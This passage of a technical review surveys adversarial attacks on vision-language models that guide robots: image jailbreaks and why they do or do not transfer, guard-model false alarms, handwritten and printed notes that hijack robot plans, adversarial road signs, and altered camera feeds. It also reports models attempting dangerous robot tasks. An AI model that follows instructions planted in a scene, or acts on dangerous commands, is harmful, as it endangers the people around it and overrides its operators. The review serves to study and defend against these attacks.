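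The image transferred better when it was made using more of these related versions. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked one, two or eight versions and tested the image on a version they had left out. With eight, the attack scored close to the maximum except on the version with two-stage training, which still resisted.

A likely reason is that each round of extra training changes some of the details that an image could exploit. An image that must work on eight slightly different versions has to rely more on what they share: the encoder, the language model and a connector trained from the same starting values. It also works on a ninth version that has all three, but not on one with a different connector. The mixed groups of eight had much less in common, so an image that worked on all of them could still depend on quirks of each model.

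To use this against a robot, an attacker would need several near copies of its model. An attacker who knew which public model the developers started from could try to make these copies by training that model further. Heavy retraining by the developers can defeat this approach. For example, π0.5 resisted patches made on PaliGemma, the model it was built from.

### Changes to the input and changes to the internal representation

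To explain why some attacks fail to transfer, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model. They say attacks on its internal representation (the numbers it computes while processing the input) transfer only if the two models' representations are aligned.

The proof uses a simple model that computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is an internal vector of H numbers and w holds the weights that turn it into an output. A second model has the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to x changes both outputs equally.

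Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal vector instead. The first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If the rotation is random and the attacker has chosen the δ that harms the first model most, the share of the harm that carries over, R, averages zero and has variance 1/H. Large values are very unlikely:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−(H−1)t²/2).

For H = 4,096, a common size for language models with seven or eight billion parameters, R is typically below 2%. The chance that at least a tenth of the harm carries over is less than three in a billion.

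Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pixels transferred well, but changes to the network's internal values mostly did not. Allowing larger internal changes strengthened the attack on the original classifier without improving transfer.

Attacks on language models used an optimised sequence of 80 internal vectors placed before the request. These attacks rarely worked on independently developed models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model. The internal vectors of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the independent models.

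### How well this explanation fits vision-language models

An altered photograph is a change to the input, so the proof alone would imply that image jailbreaks transfer. Gupta and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating text as the real input of a vision-language model. On this view, a picture acts more like a change to the language model's internal state, because the connector inserts the picture's vectors directly among those of the words.

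Their experiments give this some support. They optimised a string of text on two Prismatic models at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% and was often higher on models with a related language model, while the image encoder made little difference. They also found that no two models produced similar vectors for the same pictures just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised those vectors directly, the attack transferred. This is consistent with the finding that the version with two-stage training resisted attack, but an attacker who can only change what the camera captures cannot skip the connector.

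This explanation fits M-Attack less well, because its images pass through an encoder before they reach the language model and still mislead models from several companies. Gupta and colleagues note that most image attacks known to transfer have an easier goal than theirs. Some are meant to produce one particular output, some change the visible meaning of the picture, and some only provoke toxic language. The researchers could not tell which of these differences matters most.

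A narrower version of their idea would fit both sets of results. Connectors differ, but all are trained to convey what a picture shows. If an altered picture has enough features of a book, each language model will receive something that means "book". Training does not make a meaningless pattern have the same effect through every connector on whether a language model answers harmful requests, so there is no reason to expect an image that relies on such a pattern to transfer.

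The experiments also covered only models that join a separate encoder to a language model. Gupta and colleagues believe that most of the largest commercial models instead learn from images and text together, and connector differences may matter less in those models.

### Images that set off false alarms

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on guard models, classifiers that screen pictures and requests before they reach the main model. They altered harmless photographs so that a guard model would flag them as unsafe and block the user's request.

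The attacker does not know what the user will write, so the method works mainly on the picture. It collects unsafe pictures, computes their vectors zⱼ with the guard model's image encoder f, and adjusts the change δ to reduce

−log P(unsafe | x + δ, prompt) − λ log[(1/N) Σⱼ e^(cos(f(x + δ), zⱼ)/τ)].

The first term rewards an "unsafe" verdict on sample prompts. The second moves the altered picture's vector closer to those of the unsafe pictures, with most weight on those already nearest. The constant λ balances the two terms, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favors the nearest pictures. Success rose from 38% with one unsafe picture to 82% with 50.

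With image changes limited to 16 brightness steps and realistic user requests, the attack succeeded in 75.6% to 85.9% of attempts on the guard model it was made for. The same images succeeded in only 0.7% to 3.7% of attempts on the other three guard models, compared with at most 0.4% for unaltered photographs. Even LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which come from the same project, shared almost no false alarms.

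Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the different image encoders, although they did not test encoders separately from the rest of each model. They also did not try to increase transfer with random crops or several surrogates, because their imagined attacker is a company that wants to disrupt a competitor's service without affecting its own filter. The transfer rates of 0.7% to 3.7% therefore come from attacks that were not designed to transfer. An attacker who wanted transfer might do much better, as M-Attack improved on AttackVLM.

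### Two jailbreak attacks that did transfer

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 58.5% success rate across 17 open and commercial models. The attack combines an altered image with a misleading text prompt and, where needed, a string of characters that deceives content filters. The text prompt alone succeeded 63% of the time on six open models, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how well the altered images work.

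A separate test isolated the image. The program adjusted it until its vector, after the encoder and connector, resembled the vectors of a written instruction to ignore safety rules. Yang and colleagues describe making the image on MiniGPT-4's encoder and testing it on six models:

| Model | Image encoder | Without attack | With the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | EVA-CLIP | 32.5% | 90.0% |
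| mPLUG-Owl2 | CLIP, large | 25.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | CLIP, giant | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP, large | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| NVLM-D-72B | InternViT | 5.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Custom | 10.0% | 17.5% |

The average across models other than the surrogate rose from 14.5% to 53.5%, which is clear evidence of transfer. Most of the increase was in models with CLIP-type encoders, while Llama 3.2, whose developer built its encoder separately, barely changed. NVLM, which uses an InternViT encoder, may only appear to be an exception. The paper's appendix describes a second image for models that need high resolution, made on InternVL-Chat-V1.5, which also uses an InternViT encoder. If NVLM received that image, its surrogate had a closely related encoder.

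The appendix gives limits on pixel changes of 128 brightness steps for the smaller image and 64 for the larger one, four to eight times M-Attack's limit. Changes this large are plainly visible and could disrupt a model's refusals by themselves. The comparison would be stronger if it included random noise of the same strength, as Pang and colleagues' patch experiment did.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, come closer to overturning the earlier negative results. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they try to find a single image that works with any harmful request. Their attack, UltraBreak, uses one surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It allows large pixel changes but restricts the image in other ways. At every step it randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the pattern, and it penalises sharp differences between neighbouring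 pixels. It also rewards answers close in meaning to the desired one, instead of requiring exact words.

On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average success rate on five other open models rose from 6% without an attack to 52% with one. On three small commercial models, given a milder set of requests, it rose from 20% to 32%.

UltraBreak also adds an instruction to the user's text, which accounts for part of the gain. LLaVA-1.6 complied with 91% of the AdvBench requests because of that instruction alone. Cui and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, and the averages below leave out LLaVA-1.6 to show the image's effect more clearly:

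| Version of the attack | Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | Average of Qwen-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction, no image | 10% | 4% |
| Image without the restrictions | 63% | 13% |
| Image with the restrictions, exact wording required | 58% | 24% |
| Full method | 73% | 46% |

Like the images in the earlier failures, the unrestricted image often succeeded on the surrogate model but rarely on the others. Adding the restrictions raised success on the other models from 13% to 46%. This result supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that a more restricted image might transfer better.

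With the restrictions in place, letter-like shapes appeared in the image. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because developers train many models to read text.

### Goal, surrogates and perturbation budget

The perturbation budget does not explain which attacks transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues' images had no stated limit and failed to transfer, while M-Attack's transferred with a limit of 16 brightness steps. A larger budget can strengthen an attack that already transfers, as it did for M-Attack, but it can also let the program exploit more of one model's quirks.

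The number of surrogates matters less than their relation to the target and how the attacker uses them. Eight mixed models failed as surrogates where eight close relatives of the target succeeded, and UltraBreak needed only one surrogate. M-Attack and UltraBreak both move or resize the image at random during optimisation, which Schaeffer et al. and Shi et al. did not do. Yang et al. do not report doing it either, but they stopped after 50 or 100 steps, which may have limited overfitting to the surrogate.

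The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal. To make a model describe a different object, the attacker has to change what the picture appears to show, and any competent model should describe that change. A universal jailbreak has to override a model's refusals for requests the attacker has not seen. UltraBreak shows that this is possible across models, but it raised the success rate on commercial models only from 20% without an attack to 32%, a far smaller effect than M-Attack's.

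### Which results apply to a robot's safety constraints

Hiding a laptop or making it look like a book causes the model to misdescribe the scene, so the failure of jailbreaks to transfer is little evidence that this kind of attack would also fail. This is clearest for Brunke and colleagues' robot, which labels objects by comparing CLIP vectors directly, without a connector or language model. Differences between connectors therefore cannot protect it.

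*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA models that had different image encoders but the same language model, using pictures altered to spoil the models' captions and answers. The attacks transferred well between models with encoders from the same family, but poorly between families. A shared encoder therefore does make attacks of this kind transfer more easily, though the encoders tested were designed to resist adversarial images, and ordinary ones may behave differently.

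Encoders also rely on different parts of a picture, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026). One may spread its attention over several regions while another concentrates on a few small patches, so an image that hides the laptop from one encoder may leave intact the part that another uses to recognise it. The areas that an existing method, VT-Attack, changed most had almost no relation to the regions that the accompanying text referred to (rank correlation 0.05), so an attacker who wants to hide one particular object would need to aim more carefully.

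The jailbreak results would apply more directly to an attack meant to make the model answer "nothing to avoid" whatever the scene contained, because such an image, like a universal jailbreak, would have to control the answer itself. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that a simple version of this attack would fail on a second, unrelated model. UltraBreak's results suggest that a better version might sometimes succeed.

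The guard-model experiment is the closest match to a false constraint, because its images made a model report a danger that was not there. Images made for one guard model misled any given second one in at most 3.7% of attempts, so the joint success rate could be no higher than that. A robot that accepted a constraint only when two such models agreed would have rejected nearly all of these false alarms.

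That protection depends on the attacker lacking access to the second model. An attacker with both models' parameters could optimise one image against the two together and would not need transfer. Shi and colleagues did not try this, but Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke eight models with one image in about as many steps as they needed for a single model.

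## Printed words that mislead many models and the robots that use them

The attacks described so far require computation, and most also require access to at least one open model. A typographic attack may need only a pen and a sticky note. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues put handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP classified the objects as whatever the labels named. The same attack works on many later models because they can also read text in images.

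### Handwritten notes and 99 image-text models

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested 99 CLIP-type models. Nine people took 1,162 photographs with their phones, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The team then made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing painted over in the note's own colour and one with the same word typed back onto the note. For each picture, the model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

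With the writing covered, most models were right at least 97% of the time. The handwritten words cut accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the typed words by 36. About 69% of the typed words that misled an average model also misled it when handwritten. An attacker can therefore test notes on a computer, and one that works there has a fair chance of working on paper.

The writing affected some models far more than others. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders fell from 99% to 32%. Thirteen models changed by less than two points, and most of those did slightly better with the writing. But these thirteen were trained on little data and identified only 73% to 91% of the objects even with the writing covered, so they had probably not learned to read. Among models that were at least 98% accurate without the writing, the smallest loss was 6.5 points.

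Training data and encoder design account for much of the spread. The percentages below are accuracies on the photographs with handwritten notes:

| What differed between the models | More easily misled | Less easily misled |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of the training data | 71.2% (filtered with OpenAI's CLIP) | 88.7% (unfiltered) |
| Type of encoder, both trained by OpenAI | 35.8% (convolutional networks) | 43.6% (transformers) |
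| Training objective, on the same data | 69.0% (CLIP) | 75.8% (SigLIP) |
| Patch size, on the LAION-2B data | 61.9% to 70.9% (14 pixels) | 74.7% (32 pixels) |

The 17.5-point gap in the first row suggests how much weakness a model can inherit from training data filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. A model's parameter count made no noticeable difference, but larger notes misled models more often.

All the models saw the same photographs, so their individual error rates set a minimum for how often they failed together. The OpenAI encoder used in LLaVA-1.6 was wrong on 66.2% of the photographs, and OpenAI's largest convolutional encoder was wrong on 68.0%. The two encoders must therefore have both failed on at least 34.1% of the photographs, even though they have different architectures.

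Westerhoff and colleagues also tested twelve larger models that answer in text, with the same two names to choose from. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

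Both LLaVA models use the encoder that, by itself, was right on only 33.9% of the photographs. The larger LLaVA model was still right on 84.9%, so the encoder's output must contain enough information for a strong language model to identify the object. GPT-4o was wrong on 3.2% of the photographs, so at most that share could have misled both GPT-4o and Claude.

Building a more resistant encoder into LLaVA did not help. On its own, the new encoder lost 25 points, compared with 65 for the original encoder. But the LLaVA model built on it scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA. The team tried only one small language model and did not tune the training, so this is weak evidence that encoders don't matter. It does mean that a designer has to test the whole model, not just the encoder.

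### How written words reach CLIP's image vector

CLIP's usual image encoder is a transformer. It turns each patch of the image into a vector and adds one more vector, called the class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the final image vector. Components called attention heads copy this information in every layer, each weighting some patches more than others.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how this system processes written words. They overlaid wrong names on photographs, then trained two simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Object accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, while word accuracy stayed low through the first half of the encoder and then rose sharply, to more than 99% at the last layer.

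To find the heads responsible, they measured how much of each head's attention fell on writing:

T = Σₓ (attention to patches with text in picture x / attention to all patches in picture x).

In a small version of CLIP, a few attention heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All were in the second half of the encoder, and the printed word became easy to detect only after the layers containing these heads.

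The team then made each of these heads give a fraction α of its attention to the class token and the remaining 1 − α to the patches. Raising α weakened the attack and lowering it strengthened the attack, which is good evidence that these heads carry the word into the final vector.

The defence, also called Dyslexify, stops selected heads from adding anything to the class token. A program goes through the heads in order of T and switches off each one whose removal improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops before the loss on ordinary pictures reaches one percentage point. It switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on a standard set of photographs with added words, and by up to 31 points on other sets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly stayed within a point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on aircraft types.

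*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) finds the reading heads without labelled pictures. The method breaks down each head's output into many features and compares the pictures that activate each one. Pictures that activate an object feature tend to look alike, while those that activate a reading feature may have nothing in common except similar writing. Heads whose features mostly respond to such mixed pictures are therefore likely to be reading heads.

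Turning those heads' attention away from the patches improved accuracy by up to 46.9%, for a loss of up to 1% on ordinary pictures. The 46.9% is the best result from five versions of CLIP and four test sets, so a designer should expect less. Another version of the method suppresses a head only when

(φ − μ)/σ > θ,

where φ is the strength of the head's output, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on pictures without text, and θ is a chosen threshold. This leaves most ordinary pictures unaffected.

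*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) changes the text prompt instead and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. The method learns an extra token that goes into the prompt with each object's name. With the token at the beginning of the prompt, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 44.1% on pictures with added words and from 46.8% to 63.1% on photographs with real labels. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 61.6% to 60.5%.

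These defences reduce the effect without removing it. Defense-Prefix changes a list of object names, so it would suit Brunke and colleagues' robot but not a model such as LLaVA, which has no such list. Dyslexify needs access to the encoder, so a robot's designer could apply it to an open model but not to GPT-4o.

### Why the attacker needs no surrogate

M-Attack needs surrogate models because one encoder may represent a pattern as a book while another may not. Written words avoid this problem because developers want their models to read signs, packaging and documents. An attacker can therefore expect any capable model to read a clear note, even without knowing which model the robot uses.

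*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models agree on what they read. Each of the 300 images made for the study had two overlaid texts of equal length, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people who checked the images read both texts correctly 96% of the time. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read the outlined text almost as well as people did in most tests, but got the shaded text fully right in at most 1% of images. When instructions explained the two layers, most models reported more text but invented much of it.

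With those instructions, the six models' error rates on the outlined text add up to 17.3%, so all six transcribed it exactly in at least 82.7% of the images. Consulting several models would therefore rarely have revealed the second text. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and all six models switched to the shaded text, reading it correctly in 94% to 100% of images. A robot might likewise read one message from across a room and another up close, though this study used only image files.

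Models that read the same words may still respond to them differently. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images and asked four models to follow the instructions in them. They also submitted the same requests as ordinary text:

| Model | Ordinary text | Image, best letter size | Image turned by 30° | Image heavily blurred |
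|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 37.7% | 26.7% |

Mistral complied with requests in images almost ten times as often as GPT-4o. GPT-4o can read such images, so most of that gap probably comes from its refusals. Rotating the image 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on three of the models but made no difference on GPT-4o, where the rate was already low.

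On all four models, letters 6 pixels high worked much less often than larger ones, and success levelled off at 10 to 12 pixels. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two separate models to measure the distance between each image's vector and the vector of the same request as text. Success rose as this distance shrank, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across letter sizes for the four target models. Much of that correlation comes from the smallest letters, since success hardly changed above 12 pixels while the vectors kept getting closer. An attacker could use this measure to check that a sign is readable, but not to predict whether a particular model will follow the sign's instruction.

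The percentages come from requests for harmful text, so they do not apply to a robot that reads a sign while doing an ordinary task.

### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) designs signs to change what a drone or vehicle does. A language model proposes short commands and learns which ones worked on the target model. A search program then looks for the combination of words and colours that works on the most pictures of a scene. The attacker has to query the target model and know what instructions the robot gives it, but does not need the model's parameters.

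In one task, a drone had to make an emergency landing on the emptier of two rooftops. In another, a drone looked for a police car while the attacker labelled a different car. In the third, a car had to choose a safe action in traffic, such as braking for pedestrians. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the attacker's goal, on pictures that the search had not used:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, sign |
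|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL made many of these mistakes without any sign, so the signs raised its rate of mistakes by only 18 to 52 points. GPT-4o did better on ordinary pictures but was easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text.

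They also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o output a command to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In a flight simulator, adding a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, up from none without a sign.

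The choice of words mattered more than the colours. The landing attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 6.3% of cases with poorly chosen words in optimised colours, 25.5% with better words in plain colours, and 72.8% with both optimised. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed driving decisions, so an attacker could hide a sign's meaning from bystanders who don't read the language.

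In CHAI, Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean that a sign works in new pictures, not on new models. They optimised the signs separately for GPT-4o and InternVL and did not report how well a sign made for one worked on the other. The words would probably carry over better than the colours, but CHAI does not report how often the same sign worked on both models, so it cannot confirm this.

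On the real vehicle, GPT-4o's output included the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but its recommendation was to drive on because of the sign. If the robot had used the model only to list hazards, it might still have received the right constraint. A safety filter with its own geometric barrier around the obstacle would also have stopped the vehicle, whatever the model's recommendation.

### Written notes on a robot's worktable

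In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested the same notes on several models, which CHAI did not do. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with one of 20 printed notes below the baskets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B each received the photograph and a command to put a fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan for a robot arm. The arm never moved, so the results cover only the plans.

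The study covered three table layouts and three versions of the command, with ten repetitions of each combination. Including a harmless control note, this made 5,670 trials. Where success varied with the command, the table gives the range:

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking basket label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
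| Instruction that claims authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

A new sorting rule worked only when the command already contained one, so more detailed instructions can give an attacker more to change.

The notes were not made for any particular model, yet two of them often worked on each of the three. One had an average success rate of 80%, so its three rates add up to about 240%. Even if the failures overlapped as little as possible, that note must have misled all three models at once in about 40% of cases, and a majority vote among them would have failed at least that often. The other note averaged 67%, which guarantees almost no joint success, though the real joint rate may be much higher.

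In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. However, the answer format had the model name the item and basket before explaining the choice, so the explanation may only justify a choice already made.

They also conclude that Qwen resisted mainly by overlooking the notes, and that it always complied when it mentioned one. But in their own counts, Qwen complied in 90 trials and explicitly rejected the note in about 345, so it followed roughly a fifth of the notes it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but Qwen seems to have been better at rejecting the notes as well as mentioning them less often.

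Simple defences worked well. An instruction to ignore text in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o, 0.3% on Gemini and zero on Qwen. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query reduced it to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. When software found and covered the text before the picture reached the model, none of the 5,400 attacks succeeded.

Westerhoff and colleagues had also tried a warning about misleading text, but it had almost no effect. Their notes changed which object the model identified, while most of Samarakoon and colleagues' notes gave instructions. A model can probably ignore an instruction more easily than it can undo a word's effect on its image encoder. The failed warning is the more relevant result for robot systems that rely on object labels, such as Brunke and colleagues'.

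Covering all text would also remove useful information. For example, CORE infers one of its rules from a wet-floor sign, and a home robot may need to read the label on a bottle of bleach.

### Stickers in a simulated household

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) traced how a misread label affected a simulated robot's movements. The robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the route, closer to the robot's starting point than the object was.

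Without an attack, the robot completed 10 of 1,199 test episodes and failed another 49 only at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu used these 59 episodes so that they could attribute any new error to the sticker. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 67.8%. In 37 cases it took the sticker. In the other three it took a knife that stood in front of the sticker, because the words were visible behind the knife in the cropped picture.

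The robot also stored the wrong label in a three-dimensional map of the home. In some episodes it read the sticker early, explored for several more seconds, and then returned to the saved location to pick up the sticker. Systems that query a vision-language model only once per task have a similar problem.

Iranmanesh and Liu suggest checking the label again just before the robot grasps an object. That would help if a bad viewing angle caused the first error. However, the sticker was still in view when the robot picked up the object, so the same model could easily repeat the error. They also suggest confirming a label from several angles and treating any object with printed text as suspicious, but did not test these ideas.

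### Would DETIC have ignored the stickers?

The original robot software uses a detector called DETIC to locate and name objects. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that DETIC is not vulnerable to printed words because, unlike CLIP, it does not represent images and text in a shared space. They therefore added CLIP to the robot to study the attack. DETIC still located the objects, but CLIP's label replaced DETIC's whenever CLIP's similarity score passed 0.28.

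They did not try the stickers on the unmodified robot, so they have not shown that DETIC ignores printed words. Their explanation is also incomplete. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced DETIC in 2022, made it recognise new object names by comparing its image features with CLIP's vectors for those names. DETIC has a separate image network trained mainly on labelled pictures, so it may well be less sensitive to writing than CLIP, but it would take an experiment to find out how much less.

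The robot could not have benefited from any resistance DETIC had to the printed words. DETIC marked the stickers as objects, but the software discarded its names for them because CLIP's score was high enough. Iranmanesh and Liu do not report those names. Even if DETIC had called a sticker "paper" or "book", the robot had no rule for using that as evidence against CLIP's label.

Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. In ordinary scenes, the correct objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that the stickers score in the same range as the correct objects. The robot would need a different kind of evidence to tell a sticker from the correct object.

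### Adding a source that does not read

A second source that ignores writing would address this attack more directly than another model that reads well. It could be a version of CLIP with its reading heads switched off, a detector shown in tests to ignore print, or lidar, which cannot read print. The robot could also query the same vision-language model twice, once with the original picture and once with the text covered.

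If the robot kept every safety constraint that either picture produced, a note could add a false constraint but could not remove a needed one that the model would find in the covered picture. A real wet-floor sign would still work, because the model could read it in the original. The method depends on software that finds all the text, and Samarakoon and colleagues tested theirs only on clearly printed notes in a fixed position. Small, disguised or partly hidden writing could be harder to find, and covering a note stuck to the laptop might also hide part of the laptop.

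A model that does not read text can still misinterpret a picture. Attacks that change individual pixels, for example, also work on DINOv2. An attacker who knew about such a model would need a note to mislead the model that reads and something else to mislead the one that does not, and both would have to work in the same scene. None of these studies tested this combination.

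## Five frontier models controlling a robot with blurred or altered camera images

An attacker who can edit a robot's video after the cameras capture it can use the same trick on models that read and models that don't. If the edited picture shows a book where the laptop stands, every model that receives it will see a book. RoboSpoof, a study by the company Robocurve, tested this kind of attack on a real robot. Robocurve is a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. In November, Antipov (2026) reported the study's design and results in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*.

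### Five dangerous tasks under three conditions

Five models each controlled a two-armed robot in turn: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Each model received images from three cameras, identified the objects and chose a movement. After each action it received new images and chose again.

The researchers gave the models five tasks that they should have recognised as dangerous:

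- stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll
- lowering a socket on an extension cord into water
- pouring water into a toaster
- mixing bleach with ammonia
- making a person a drink from a bottle of bleach

The correct response was always to refuse. For safety, the bottles and cups were empty and the socket had no power.

Each model received normal, blurred and altered images. The altered images showed apples in place of the doll and the socket, a cooking pot in place of the toaster, and labels of ordinary drinks on the bottles of chemicals, while the real objects stayed where they were.

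The experiment had 900 trials, 300 for each kind of image. If these were divided equally, each model had 60 trials with each kind of image, or 12 per task. A separate AI model judged whether the robot's controller had attempted the task. The researchers did not check where the objects ended up, so the results measure dangerous decisions, not injuries or accidents.

### How often the models went ahead

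With normal images, the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials (27%). Blurring or altering the images removed most of the remaining caution:

| Trials | Attempts with blurred images | Attempts with altered images |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks | 263 of 300 (88%) | 291 of 300 (97%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45% | 85% |
| Each of the other four models | 97–100% | almost always |
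| Stabbing task, all models | 85% | 100% |
| Drink task, all models | 97% | 100% |

The 27% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including three from RoboSpoof, on a different set of dangerous tasks, using a two-armed robot with three cameras and unaltered images. When the models controlled the position of the robot's grippers, they refused only 18% of 612 trials. Some of the hazards were less obvious, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. RoboSpoof's normal-image rate is therefore a baseline only for its own tasks and can't be used as a general estimate of how often these models accept dangerous commands.

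RoboSpoof ran each model separately and did not directly measure a joint success rate, but for the altered images the rate can be calculated from the published figures. Gemini attempted the dangerous task in 51 of 60 trials (85%). Its other nine trials were the only ones in that condition without an attempt, so the other four models attempted the task in all 240 of theirs. If one trial from each model is grouped into a set of five, all five models attempt the task in 51 of the 60 sets, however the trials are matched. A majority vote would have approved the task in every set, since at least four of the five models attempted it each time.

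Combining models could help slightly more with the blurred images. Gemini made 27 attempts in 60 trials, and the other four models made 236 in 240. All five would therefore have gone ahead together in 23 to 27 of 60 sets, or 38% to 45%. A majority vote would have stopped the robot in at most two sets. A rule that stopped the robot when any model declined would have worked in 55% to 62% of sets, but nearly all of that protection comes from Gemini. Without Gemini, the same rule would have stopped the robot in at most four sets.

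With blurred images, Gemini also attempted the drink task more often than the stabbing task. In the stabbing task, nine of the 60 trials across all five models had no attempt. At most four of these were other models' trials, so Gemini made no attempt in at least five of its 12. In the drink task, only two of the 60 trials had no attempt, so Gemini made an attempt in at least ten of its 12. One possible reason is that a blurred doll can keep a human outline, while a bottle of bleach with an unreadable label looks like any other bottle.

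Gemini's rates are also uncertain because each condition had only 60 trials. A standard 95% interval is about 33% to 58% for the blurred images and 74% to 92% for the altered ones. Antipov reports no trials with harmless tasks, and such trials would help explain Gemini's lower rates. If Gemini also declined to cut a real apple in 15% of trials, its nine refusals with altered images would not mean that it had detected the deception.

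### The limit set by a shared camera feed

Unlike M-Attack's images, RoboSpoof's altered images plainly showed the false object, and a person watching the same video could also have been deceived. If the image shows an apple, agreeing to cut it is a reasonable decision, so the attack does not depend on a weakness in the model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had partly resisted M-Attack-V2, but they attempted every task when given the altered images.

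Suppose z is the set of images that the cameras would deliver if a real apple lay on the table. Each of n models gives an answer fᵢ(z), and g is the combination rule:

decision = g(f₁(z), f₂(z), …, fₙ(z)).

If the attacker replaces the real images of the doll with z, every input to this formula is the same as for a real apple, so the decision must be the same too, apart from random variation in the models' answers. Adding models or changing g cannot help unless the robot also refuses to cut real apples. This differs from correlated errors in general, where two models make the same mistake although the picture contains enough information for one of them to be right.

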